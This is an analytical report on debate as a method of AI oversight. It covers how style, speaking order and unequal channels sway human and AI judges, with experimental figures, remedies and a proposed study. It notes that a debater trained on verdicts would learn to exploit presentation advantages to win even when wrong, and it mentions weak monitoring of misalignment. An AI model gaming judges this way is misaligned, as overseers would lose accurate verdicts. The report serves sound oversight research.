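4 stories × (1 plain + 4 styles × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68

In the "anchoring" style, a debater kept returning to the facts from its opening and based all its arguments on them. In the verbose style, it used more words and added a supporting reason. In the other two styles, it used either legal or forensic jargon or a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false dilemma.

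| Style | Shift towards the altered side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each one. The four estimates are also too close together to rank, so they don't show that verbosity is the most dangerous tactic or that fallacies are the least dangerous.

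When the first speaker had the altered style, 66.9% of judges sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker had it. Moving the style from one speaker to the other would therefore change about 17 verdicts in 100, twice the pooled shift of 8.6 points.

Unscreened debates would probably move people by less than 8.6 points, because each altered debate in the experiment had to sway at least one of six AI judges and move none of them the other way. The AI judges shifted by about 25 points, calculated from the published table of verdicts, which is three times the human shift. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever worked, over far more attempts, so the screened debates may be a reasonable guide to what training would produce.

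I think a more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the style.

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Nobody told the judge that the jargon was empty or that the dilemma was false, although an opponent in a debate is supposed to point out such flaws. The experiment therefore shows that judges don't reliably discount style on their own, but it didn't test how they would react if an opponent drew attention to it.

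Judges found the alteration hard to spot. About 55% of those who judged an altered debate reported noticing biased argument, but so did 49% of those who judged a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the altered side. They sided with it less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), though this may be partly because the question came after the verdict, and people are quick to find fault with a side they have already rejected. They were no better at identifying the culprit, because the altered side was right half the time and distrusting it didn't help.

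### Who speaks first

Judges in the same experiment picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial order effect. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference may also be because the first two stories were easier.

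Speaking order may have influenced people's verdicts. In the plain debates, 71% of people chose the first speaker. The six AI judges read the same four debates and chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, so the first speaker's case wasn't obviously stronger. With only four stories, this is weak evidence. Running each debate in both orders would have settled the question.

The order in which debaters prepare their speeches can also matter, because whoever goes later can reply. Irving and colleagues saw this in a game where two AI debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an AI judge. In six-pixel games where both sides committed to an answer in advance, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. Without that commitment, the gap was 14 points.

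### How debate designs equalise the channel

Researchers have dealt with several of these problems by putting both debaters in the same text window, which removes differences in voice, face and sound quality. Michael and colleagues also hid the debaters' identities. They held back each pair of speeches until both were ready, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write.

Word limits, such as the 100 words per turn in Carro's study, guard against differences in throughput. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters per round, of which up to 250 could be quotation, and doubled both limits for a consultant so that judges got the same amount of material from one speaker as from two. The verbose debates of Liu and colleagues suggest what happens when one side may write more, but those debates also included an extra reason, so the effect wasn't purely due to length.

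When debaters take simultaneous turns, neither sees the other's speech until the round is over, so neither can gain by replying within it. Carro and colleagues chose this format because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker, while Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, chose it to prevent an advantage for the first. The format addresses both concerns, so researchers don't need to know which is right.

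The judge still has to read one speech before the other, so Carro and colleagues also swapped the order on the page. Swapping cancels the effect of order only on average. Suppose a judge would pick the truth 73% of the time if order had no effect, and that the lean towards the first speaker in Liu's experiment was a real order effect of about 0.45 in log-odds. The judge would then pick the truth 81% of the time when it came first and 63% when it came second. The average is 72%, so the effect would barely matter to a training process that uses thousands of verdicts. But an overseer who reads one debate about one release sees only one order, so the effect does not cancel.

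None of these measures equalises style. Two debaters with 100 words each can still differ in how confident, technical or orderly they sound.

### Debate and consultancy with human judges

The human experiments by Carro and colleagues had all four of these features, and debate helped. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Others discussed the statements with a single AI consultant instead. The statements came from ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life and nuclear fusion.

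| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed to the right answer, among those who began wrong | 35% | 41% |
| Changed to the wrong answer, among those who began right | 11% | 44% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

In the debate group, people who began with the wrong answer were about three times as likely to switch as people who began with the right one. Because the group's accuracy began below 50%, random switching would also have raised it, but would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate. The consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, about equally in both directions, and left people more confident.

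The two groups' final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%, don't differ significantly. The case for debate depends on the difference between the groups' changes in accuracy, which is about 19 points (95% interval roughly 2 to 36). A more reliable estimate of debate's own effect comes from adding the people in two other conditions, who read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Among all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59% before any discussion, a smaller gain than the headline figure.

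The channels also differed, since people chatted with the consultant and could question it but read the debate as a finished transcript. In experiments by Anderl and colleagues, a conversational format made people less likely to notice errors in answers, so the chat format might explain some of consultancy's poor performance. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Michael and colleagues let judges question the speakers in both procedures and still found an advantage for debate.

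### Several judges

After collecting individual answers, Carro and colleagues also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

If three judges make independent errors and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

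3p² − 2p³

With p at 0.59, this comes to about 63%, close to what the researchers found, so voting seems to have worked only by averaging out individual mistakes. With p at 0.45, the same formula gives 43%, so voting slightly worsens an error that most judges share. Irving and colleagues had suggested majority votes as one remedy for judges who believe what they want to hear, but voting can only help if the judges don't all want to hear the same thing.

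Discussing the debate did not measurably improve groups' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

### Checking a claim or trusting the speaker

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that a judge's habits may matter as much as the debate's design. It tested five pairings of a stronger AI debater with a weaker AI judge on code and logic puzzles. An AI critic helped the judge in three pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objections instead of checking them.

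All of those judges were AI systems, but the distinction probably matters for human judges too, as it may have for the immigration judges who relied on printed evidence.

The written explanations in Liu's experiment offer weak support. Judges who said they had relied on physical evidence picked the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the other judges. Most of that difference came from the necklace story, where the figures were 85% and 25%. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Looking for physical evidence presumably helps when it is enough to identify the culprit.

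### How large a lead the truth needs

Whether a shift of this size would ruin a debate depends on how far ahead the truth was to begin with. In Liu's plain debates it wasn't ahead at all, as judges picked the real culprit only 51% of the time. On the scale inside σ, the altered style was worth about 0.37 to whichever side had it. If it were worth the same in other debates, giving it to the liar would have the following effect:

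| Debates | Truth wins, plain | Truth wins, liar has the style |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues, all 324 readers | 59% | 50% |

This calculation is rough, because nobody has tested these styles in either setting and the value of 0.37 could plausibly be anything from 0.13 to 0.60. It suggests that presentation is a modest problem where debaters can quote decisive evidence, and a severe one where the judge has little besides the arguments to rely on. Much of AI oversight probably falls between the two.

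### Voice, video and mixed debates

The judges read all of these debates as text. None of the experiments compared text with voice or video, put a debater in the room with the judge, or gave the two sides different media. Liu and colleagues deliberately left out biases that they couldn't produce through text alone. These are only the better-known experiments in a growing field, so others may have tested spoken debates.

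None of these experiments had a person debate an AI system in front of the same judge either, which is the kind of dispute the overseer at the payments company has to settle. Michael and colleagues came closest, using both human and GPT-4 debaters, but they always matched people with people and GPT-4 with itself. Their design would suit a mixed debate well, since it already hid who was arguing, how long each speech took to write and how much more one side could have written.

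## What follows for debate, adjudication and human review

Designers of oversight protocols have to combine studies that each cover part of the problem, which requires some inference. A worked example shows roughly how much damage a modest advantage could do.

### What an advantage could cost

If a judge picks the right side 70% of the time when neither side has an advantage, the odds of a right verdict are 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 0.85. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. Log-odds are useful here because one can add or subtract the same advantage at any starting accuracy, whereas adding percentage points could push a judge's accuracy above 100%.

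Let the advantage be 0.35, which would move an evenly split verdict by the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues found for style. Then, with σ converting log-odds back into a probability:

accuracy = σ(0.85 ± 0.35)

| Who has the advantage | Log-odds of a right verdict | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.85 | 70% |
| The wrong side | 0.50 | 62% |
| The right side | 1.20 | 77% |

The effect size used here is for style. Nobody has measured the equivalent for a channel, which could be smaller or larger. The style estimate is also uncertain, and the 62% could be anywhere from about 57% to 68% across the 95% interval that Liu and colleagues give.

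If the side that is right has the advantage as often as the side that is wrong, average accuracy is 69.5%. A company that tracked only overall accuracy would see a drop of half a point and could easily conclude that the channel made no difference.

Training a debater on these verdicts would reward it for seeking the advantage as well as for finding better arguments, provided it can control whatever produces the advantage. It can control its length and tone, but usually not the quality of its opponent's microphone. A debater that argues the right side half the time wins 50% of its debates on equal terms. With the advantage, it wins 77% when it is right and 38% when it is wrong, or 57% overall. Being right still helps more, raising the chance of winning from 30% to 70% on equal terms, so a system that can choose its own answer has good reason to choose the true one. If its answer is assigned,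 presentation is one of the few things it can improve.

When two copies of one model debate, both can learn the same habits, so the advantage should mostly cancel out. An engineer who argues against a trained model doesn't get the same training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system recommends release in 1,000 disputes with engineers, is right in 800 of them, and always has the advantage.

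| | Equal channels | AI system has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bad releases approved, out of 200 | 60 | 76 |
| Good releases blocked, out of 800 | 240 | 186 |
| Right verdicts overall | 70% | 74% |

The advantage raises overall accuracy because it usually helps the side that is right. But the judge also approves 16 more bad releases, while causing 54 fewer needless delays. The advantage does net harm if a bad release costs the company more than about three and a half times as much as a needless delay, which may well be the case at a payments company.

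### Two AI systems in one text window

When both sides communicate through the same channel, anything about the medium that makes writers generally more or less believable should mostly cancel. This is an inference from how preference models work. Style is the main difference between the sides that word limits and swapped positions don't control for.

The designer still has to choose which channel both sides will use, and the choice could matter a good deal. In the Polish experiment on health claims, true claims led false ones by about half as much in a chat window as in an article. If moving a debate from text to voice halved the truth's lead in log-odds, accuracy would fall from 70% to 60%, slightly worse than leaving the debate in text and giving the liar the advantage. This calculation relies on two large guesses: that voice would affect a debate as the chat window affected single claims,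 and that an opponent wouldn't point out the errors listeners miss. Text seems the safer default until someone tests spoken debates, and it is also cheaper.

A debate can be fair to both sides even if the judges use different equipment. If some contractors read on a phone and others on a large monitor, each contractor's device affects both debaters equally. But the contractors on phones may make more mistakes, which would make the training signal noisier.

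### A human expert disputing an AI system

Here nearly every part of the channel can differ, and the argument that the AI system gains from this has several steps.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A bad line makes a speaker less credible | Measured, mostly in quick ratings by online participants |
| Long, fast AI messages persuade more than short, slow ones | Measured, without an opponent |
| Unequal sound can affect a judgment between opposing witnesses | Measured once, with 118 people |
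| The AI system's length and the engineer's bad line add up | Inferred |
| Experienced overseers react as these participants did | Inferred |
| The effect survives when the overseer can question both sides | Inferred |

The advantage could also go to the engineer. Swedish police trainees believed a complainant more when she was in the room, while they received the accused man's denial as a short text. An engineer who speaks to the overseer in person may have a similar advantage over a written answer, even if he is wrong about the code. Equalising the channel therefore doesn't necessarily help the human side.

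American courts face a related dispute when a party offers an AI system's output as evidence. An expert witness who relies on the output must show that it is reliable. The rules are less clear when no expert testifies, for example when a witness ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an abstract by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

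The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap, but it is not in force. A federal advisory committee published a version covering "machine-generated" evidence for public comment in August 2025. The committee decided in May 2026 not to take the rule forward for the time being, as its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). It redrafted the text and planned to have experts on AI and law examine it in the autumn. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* gives October 2026 as the date of a symposium on whether the rule is needed. If the committee revives the rule, the new version will need another round of public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was over three years from taking effect.

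The redraft would ordinarily require the party offering the output to call an expert who can explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party would also have to give its opponent reasonable notice. In its draft note, the committee recognises that jurors might still see the output at trial without an expert, and that lawyers can't cross-examine it as they would a person. It therefore suggests that judges consider telling jurors that such evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it.

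All this concerns reliability, and Furman offers no evidence that jurors trust a machine too much or too little, so Rule 707 illustrates the setting but doesn't show a bias. Two of its provisions could easily be applied to code review, though no one has tested them there. The company could name someone who knows how the AI system was tested and can answer questions about it. It could also send the engineer the AI system's 1,500 words an hour before the call, so he can bring a written reply to the claims that matter. This would take an extra hour, but it might remove much of the AI system's throughput advantage without shortening its answer.

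### A reviewer who reads output and interviews staff

A reviewer often has to form one judgment from documents, some of them written by AI systems, and conversations with the people who built or used those systems, rather than choose between two opponents. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports illustrate how much the ways information reaches a reviewer can vary, even for one evaluator and one company.

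Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and took no evidence in conversation. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

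A year earlier, Anthropic had supplied non-public information in writing and verbally for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In November 2026, METR published two more pieces based on much wider access. Its staff saw a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

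Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. A reader can reread Claude's view as finished text, but she may hear an employee's view only as a remark on a call.

METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In such cases, a reviewer's impression of the person explaining the evidence could plausibly matter more than when a measurement gives a clear answer. This shows where a bias could enter, but none of it is evidence that a channel biased METR's conclusions.

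When a reviewer uses both documents and interviews, even the direction of any bias is unclear. People catch fewer errors in answers they hear than in answers they read, which would favour the staff being interviewed. A poor call connection would count against them. If staff say less on a call than they would in person, as detained immigrants seem to have done on video, the reviewer may never hear the most important point. All three effects are inferred from quite different settings.

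A reasonable precaution is to write down each factual claim from an interview, let the employee correct it, and then check it like a claim in a document. This takes time, and people may be more guarded when they know their words will be kept on file. A reviewer who wants to hear about problems nobody has dared to write down should probably keep some conversations off the record and treat what she learns as leads.

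### The same medium, and what it discards

The most obvious remedy is to have both sides use the same medium. In the Arkansas traffic courts, Hemrajani and Hobert found that the disadvantage of video shrank when litigants used the same technology, but those litigants weren't arguing against each other. In oversight the easiest medium to share is text, so the engineer types his five objections and the overseer reads them next to the AI system's answer.

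However, putting both sides on the same channel can leave the overseer less informed. If the engineer can show on a live call how a failure happens, and the overseer can stop him whenever she gets lost, moving him to text removes something that helped her find the truth. In Irving and Askell's informal trial, the honest debater lost because of an unnoticed misunderstanding. Letting the overseer type questions to both sides preserves some of the back-and-forth of a live call. The AI system will answer at once and the engineer in several minutes, so the overseer should probably see neither answer until both are ready.

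Whether levelling down is worth it depends on how much the discarded part of the channel helped the judge. In the worked example, an advantage for the wrong side lowers the judge's accuracy by eight points. If losing the live conversation reduced her accuracy on equal channels from 70% to 60%, she would do better to keep the conversation and accept the unequal channels. If it reduced her accuracy only to 68%, she would do better in text whenever the wrong side had the advantage. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for code review. Levelling up is safer where possible, for example by giving the engineer a good connection and a written summary as well.

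Transcripts preserve what was said but remove the voice. English courts, however, have worried that jurors might give a written record too much weight. In 2012 the Court of Appeal found a rape conviction unsafe because the jury had, without good reason, taken a transcript of the complainant's video interview into their deliberations. Earlier rulings allowed transcripts that helped jurors follow the evidence, for example when a witness had a strong accent or the sound was poor.

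*Impact of Evidence Type and Judicial Warning on Juror Perceptions* (2017) tested the court's concern. Sixty people were given the testimony of a witness who had found an injured neighbour, as a ten-page transcript, a 13-minute video of an actress, or both. Ratings of the witness's credibility, accuracy and truthfulness didn't differ significantly between formats. People given only the transcript rated her as less confident than those given only the video did (2.9 against 4.2 on a nine-point scale). People given both found the task less confusing than those given only the video. However, they thought she was more likely to be lying than people given only the transcript did.

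With 20 people per format, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the typical effect of bad sound. It therefore can't show that transcripts are neutral. The older research cited in the paper is mixed. Some experiments found witnesses more credible on video, while another found transcripts more influential. A transcript also can't restore words that the line dropped. The engineer would have to record himself on his own laptop, or correct the transcript afterwards, before the overseer relied on it.

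### Limits on length, speed and bad sound

Caps on length and speed have the strongest experimental support of any remedy here, because AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. But they measured persuasion, not accuracy, and a cap removes true claims as well as false ones. If a bug takes 400 words to explain, a 50-word limit reduces padding but also keeps the overseer from seeing the full explanation.

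A cap on the number of main points might do less damage than a cap on words. Each side could list its three best reasons in the window that the overseer reads before deciding, with supporting detail one click away. This suggestion is untested, and a skilled writer could pack several arguments into each point. Slowing the AI system down seems worthwhile only in a live exchange. When the overseer reads both cases after they are complete, a delay makes the process longer without making the two sides more equal.

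Requiring a *minimum sound quality* improves poor audio without discarding any information. Experiments on microphones suggest that a basic standard would give most of the benefit, though they haven't established what that standard should be. A headset costs little compared with an engineer's time. Calls that fall below the standard are a bigger problem, because refusing to hear an objection would silence the engineer completely, which is worse than letting him sound muddled. The company should instead postpone the release or take the objection in writing. Delay is harmful in an emergency, so someone has to be able to override it.

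### Warning the judge

Warnings are easy to give, but the evidence for them is poor. In the *Impact of Evidence Type and Judicial Warning on Juror Perceptions* experiment, half the people were warned before the evidence about the danger of "placing disproportionate weight on the evidence" compared with their general impression of it. The researchers expected this to make people more cautious. Among those who watched only the video, the warning instead raised ratings of how satisfactory the witness was from 3.6 to 5.4 and how reliable she was from 2.6 to 4.4. It had no significant effect on ratings of her credibility, and people who heard it found the task less clear (6.3 against 7.3).

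Only ten people saw each combination of format and warning, and the researchers tested 12 outcomes, so one or two of these results could easily be due to chance. The warning also told people to trust their overall impression. It wasn't about the channel, and an overseer reacting to a bad microphone needs nearly the opposite advice. The study with simulated Skype interviews is a closer test, and its warning about sound and picture quality left the bias about as large as before.

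A warning about only one side can also introduce a bias. The instruction in the Rule 707 note would make jurors more sceptical of machine output whether or not it was right, which corrects a bias only if they had been trusting it too much.

Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a structured task instead. Before deciding, the judge would assess each side's evidence, logic and replies to the other side. The paper cites research on courts in which such aids made decisions more consistent across judges. Judges who share a bias can be consistent without being accurate, but a checklist that makes the overseer write down which log entry supports each claim would at least direct her attention to the log rather than the voice. The checklist might add five or ten minutes to each review.

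### More judges, and a record of the channel

Voting improved accuracy after debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but it does much less to correct a bias that every judge shares. If three judges independently reach verdicts and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If all three hear the wrong side through the better channel, each is right 62% of the time and the majority 68%. Three judges with unequal channels would then do slightly worse than one judge with equal channels.

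Varying the judges' channels should work better. Suppose one overseer takes the engineer's call while two others read both cases in the same format. With the same figures, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. This assumes that the format doesn't make the two readers less accurate and that errors are independent. The second assumption is optimistic if everyone has to rely on the same misleading log.

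The judges should also vote before they talk. In deliberations between AI judges of similar types, Carro and colleagues found that minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed on more diverse panels. These findings may not hold for people, but collecting votes first is easy. Another option is to choose judges who know the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among people who knew more, so knowledge helped but most of the lead remained.

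*Recording the channel* means that the overseer notes how each side reached her, how long each case was, whether the line failed and which objections went unheard. This takes perhaps a minute. It doesn't reduce bias by itself, but once the code has run for some months, the company can check whether its mistakes are more common after bad calls. A company with 20 disputes a week would need about a year to collect 1,100, roughly enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 70% to 62% if half the disputes involved a bad call that favoured the wrong side. In practice only some bad calls would favour the wrong side, so detecting the drop would take longer.

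Such a log has the same weakness as court records, because engineers may have bad lines precisely when they are travelling, rushed or dealing with an emergency. The outcomes would also be incomplete, since a release that the overseer blocked never runs and would need separate testing. The log would still help show how often channels are unequal, which no company appears to know. An evaluator could publish something similar. METR already lists which important evidence it could discuss, and a column showing whether each item arrived as a document or in conversation would seldom reveal anything confidential.

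### An experiment that crosses speaker, channel and correctness

A decisive experiment would use code changes that the researchers have already run, so that they know which are safe. An engineer and an AI system take opposite sides on each one. The researchers randomly vary which of them is right, by using versions of the code with and without the bug, and which of them has the better channel. If a channel advantage is worth 0.35 in log-odds, and nothing else matters, judges should be right this often:

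| | AI system is right | Engineer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Equal channels | 70% | 70% |
| AI system has the better channel | 77% | 62% |
| Engineer has the better channel | 62% | 77% |

Other explanations would produce different patterns. If judges simply trusted people more than AI, the right-hand column would be higher than the left in every row. If a bad channel mainly made judges worse at telling true claims from false ones, accuracy would fall in all four cells with unequal channels, whichever speaker had the better one. Liu and colleagues used a similar design to study style, and this one extends it to human speakers and different media.

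In the first stage, the words should stay fixed. A judge might read the engineer's script, or hear it over a clear line or a poor one. The AI system's script would be presented in the same three ways, with a synthetic voice for the spoken versions. Any difference between the versions of a script would then come from the judge's perception. In the second stage, both sides would argue live and take questions, and researchers would count how many objections reached the judge. Comparing the two stages would show how much of the effect comes from what speakers manage to say, which the bail and deportation records could not separate from the judge's perception.

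To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 62% accuracy, a study would need about 550 judges per group. Three groups (equal channels, the right side favoured and the wrong side favoured) would need 1,650 people, or 275 in each cell of the table. Paying each judge $4.50, as Liu and colleagues did for a 15-minute task, would cost about $7,400 before bonuses and fees. Comparing only the 77% and 62% groups would take about 155 people in each, but without the equal-channel group the researchers couldn't tell whether unequal channels also reduced accuracy overall. Testing whether the channel matters more for the engineer than for the AI system would take around four times as many judges as testing the basic effect, even if the difference were as large as that effect.

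These numbers assume one verdict per judge and a good variety of disputes. Several dozen code changes would provide that variety, and showing each one in all six cells and in both speaking orders would keep the effect of order separate from the difficulty of each case. Online volunteers could do the first stage, but at least part of the second should use professional reviewers of code or AI output, who are harder to recruit and far more expensive.

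With 550 judges in each group, the margin of error on the difference is between five and six points, so even a null result would not rule out a true loss of four points. A company that makes thousands of these decisions might reasonably pay for a larger experiment.
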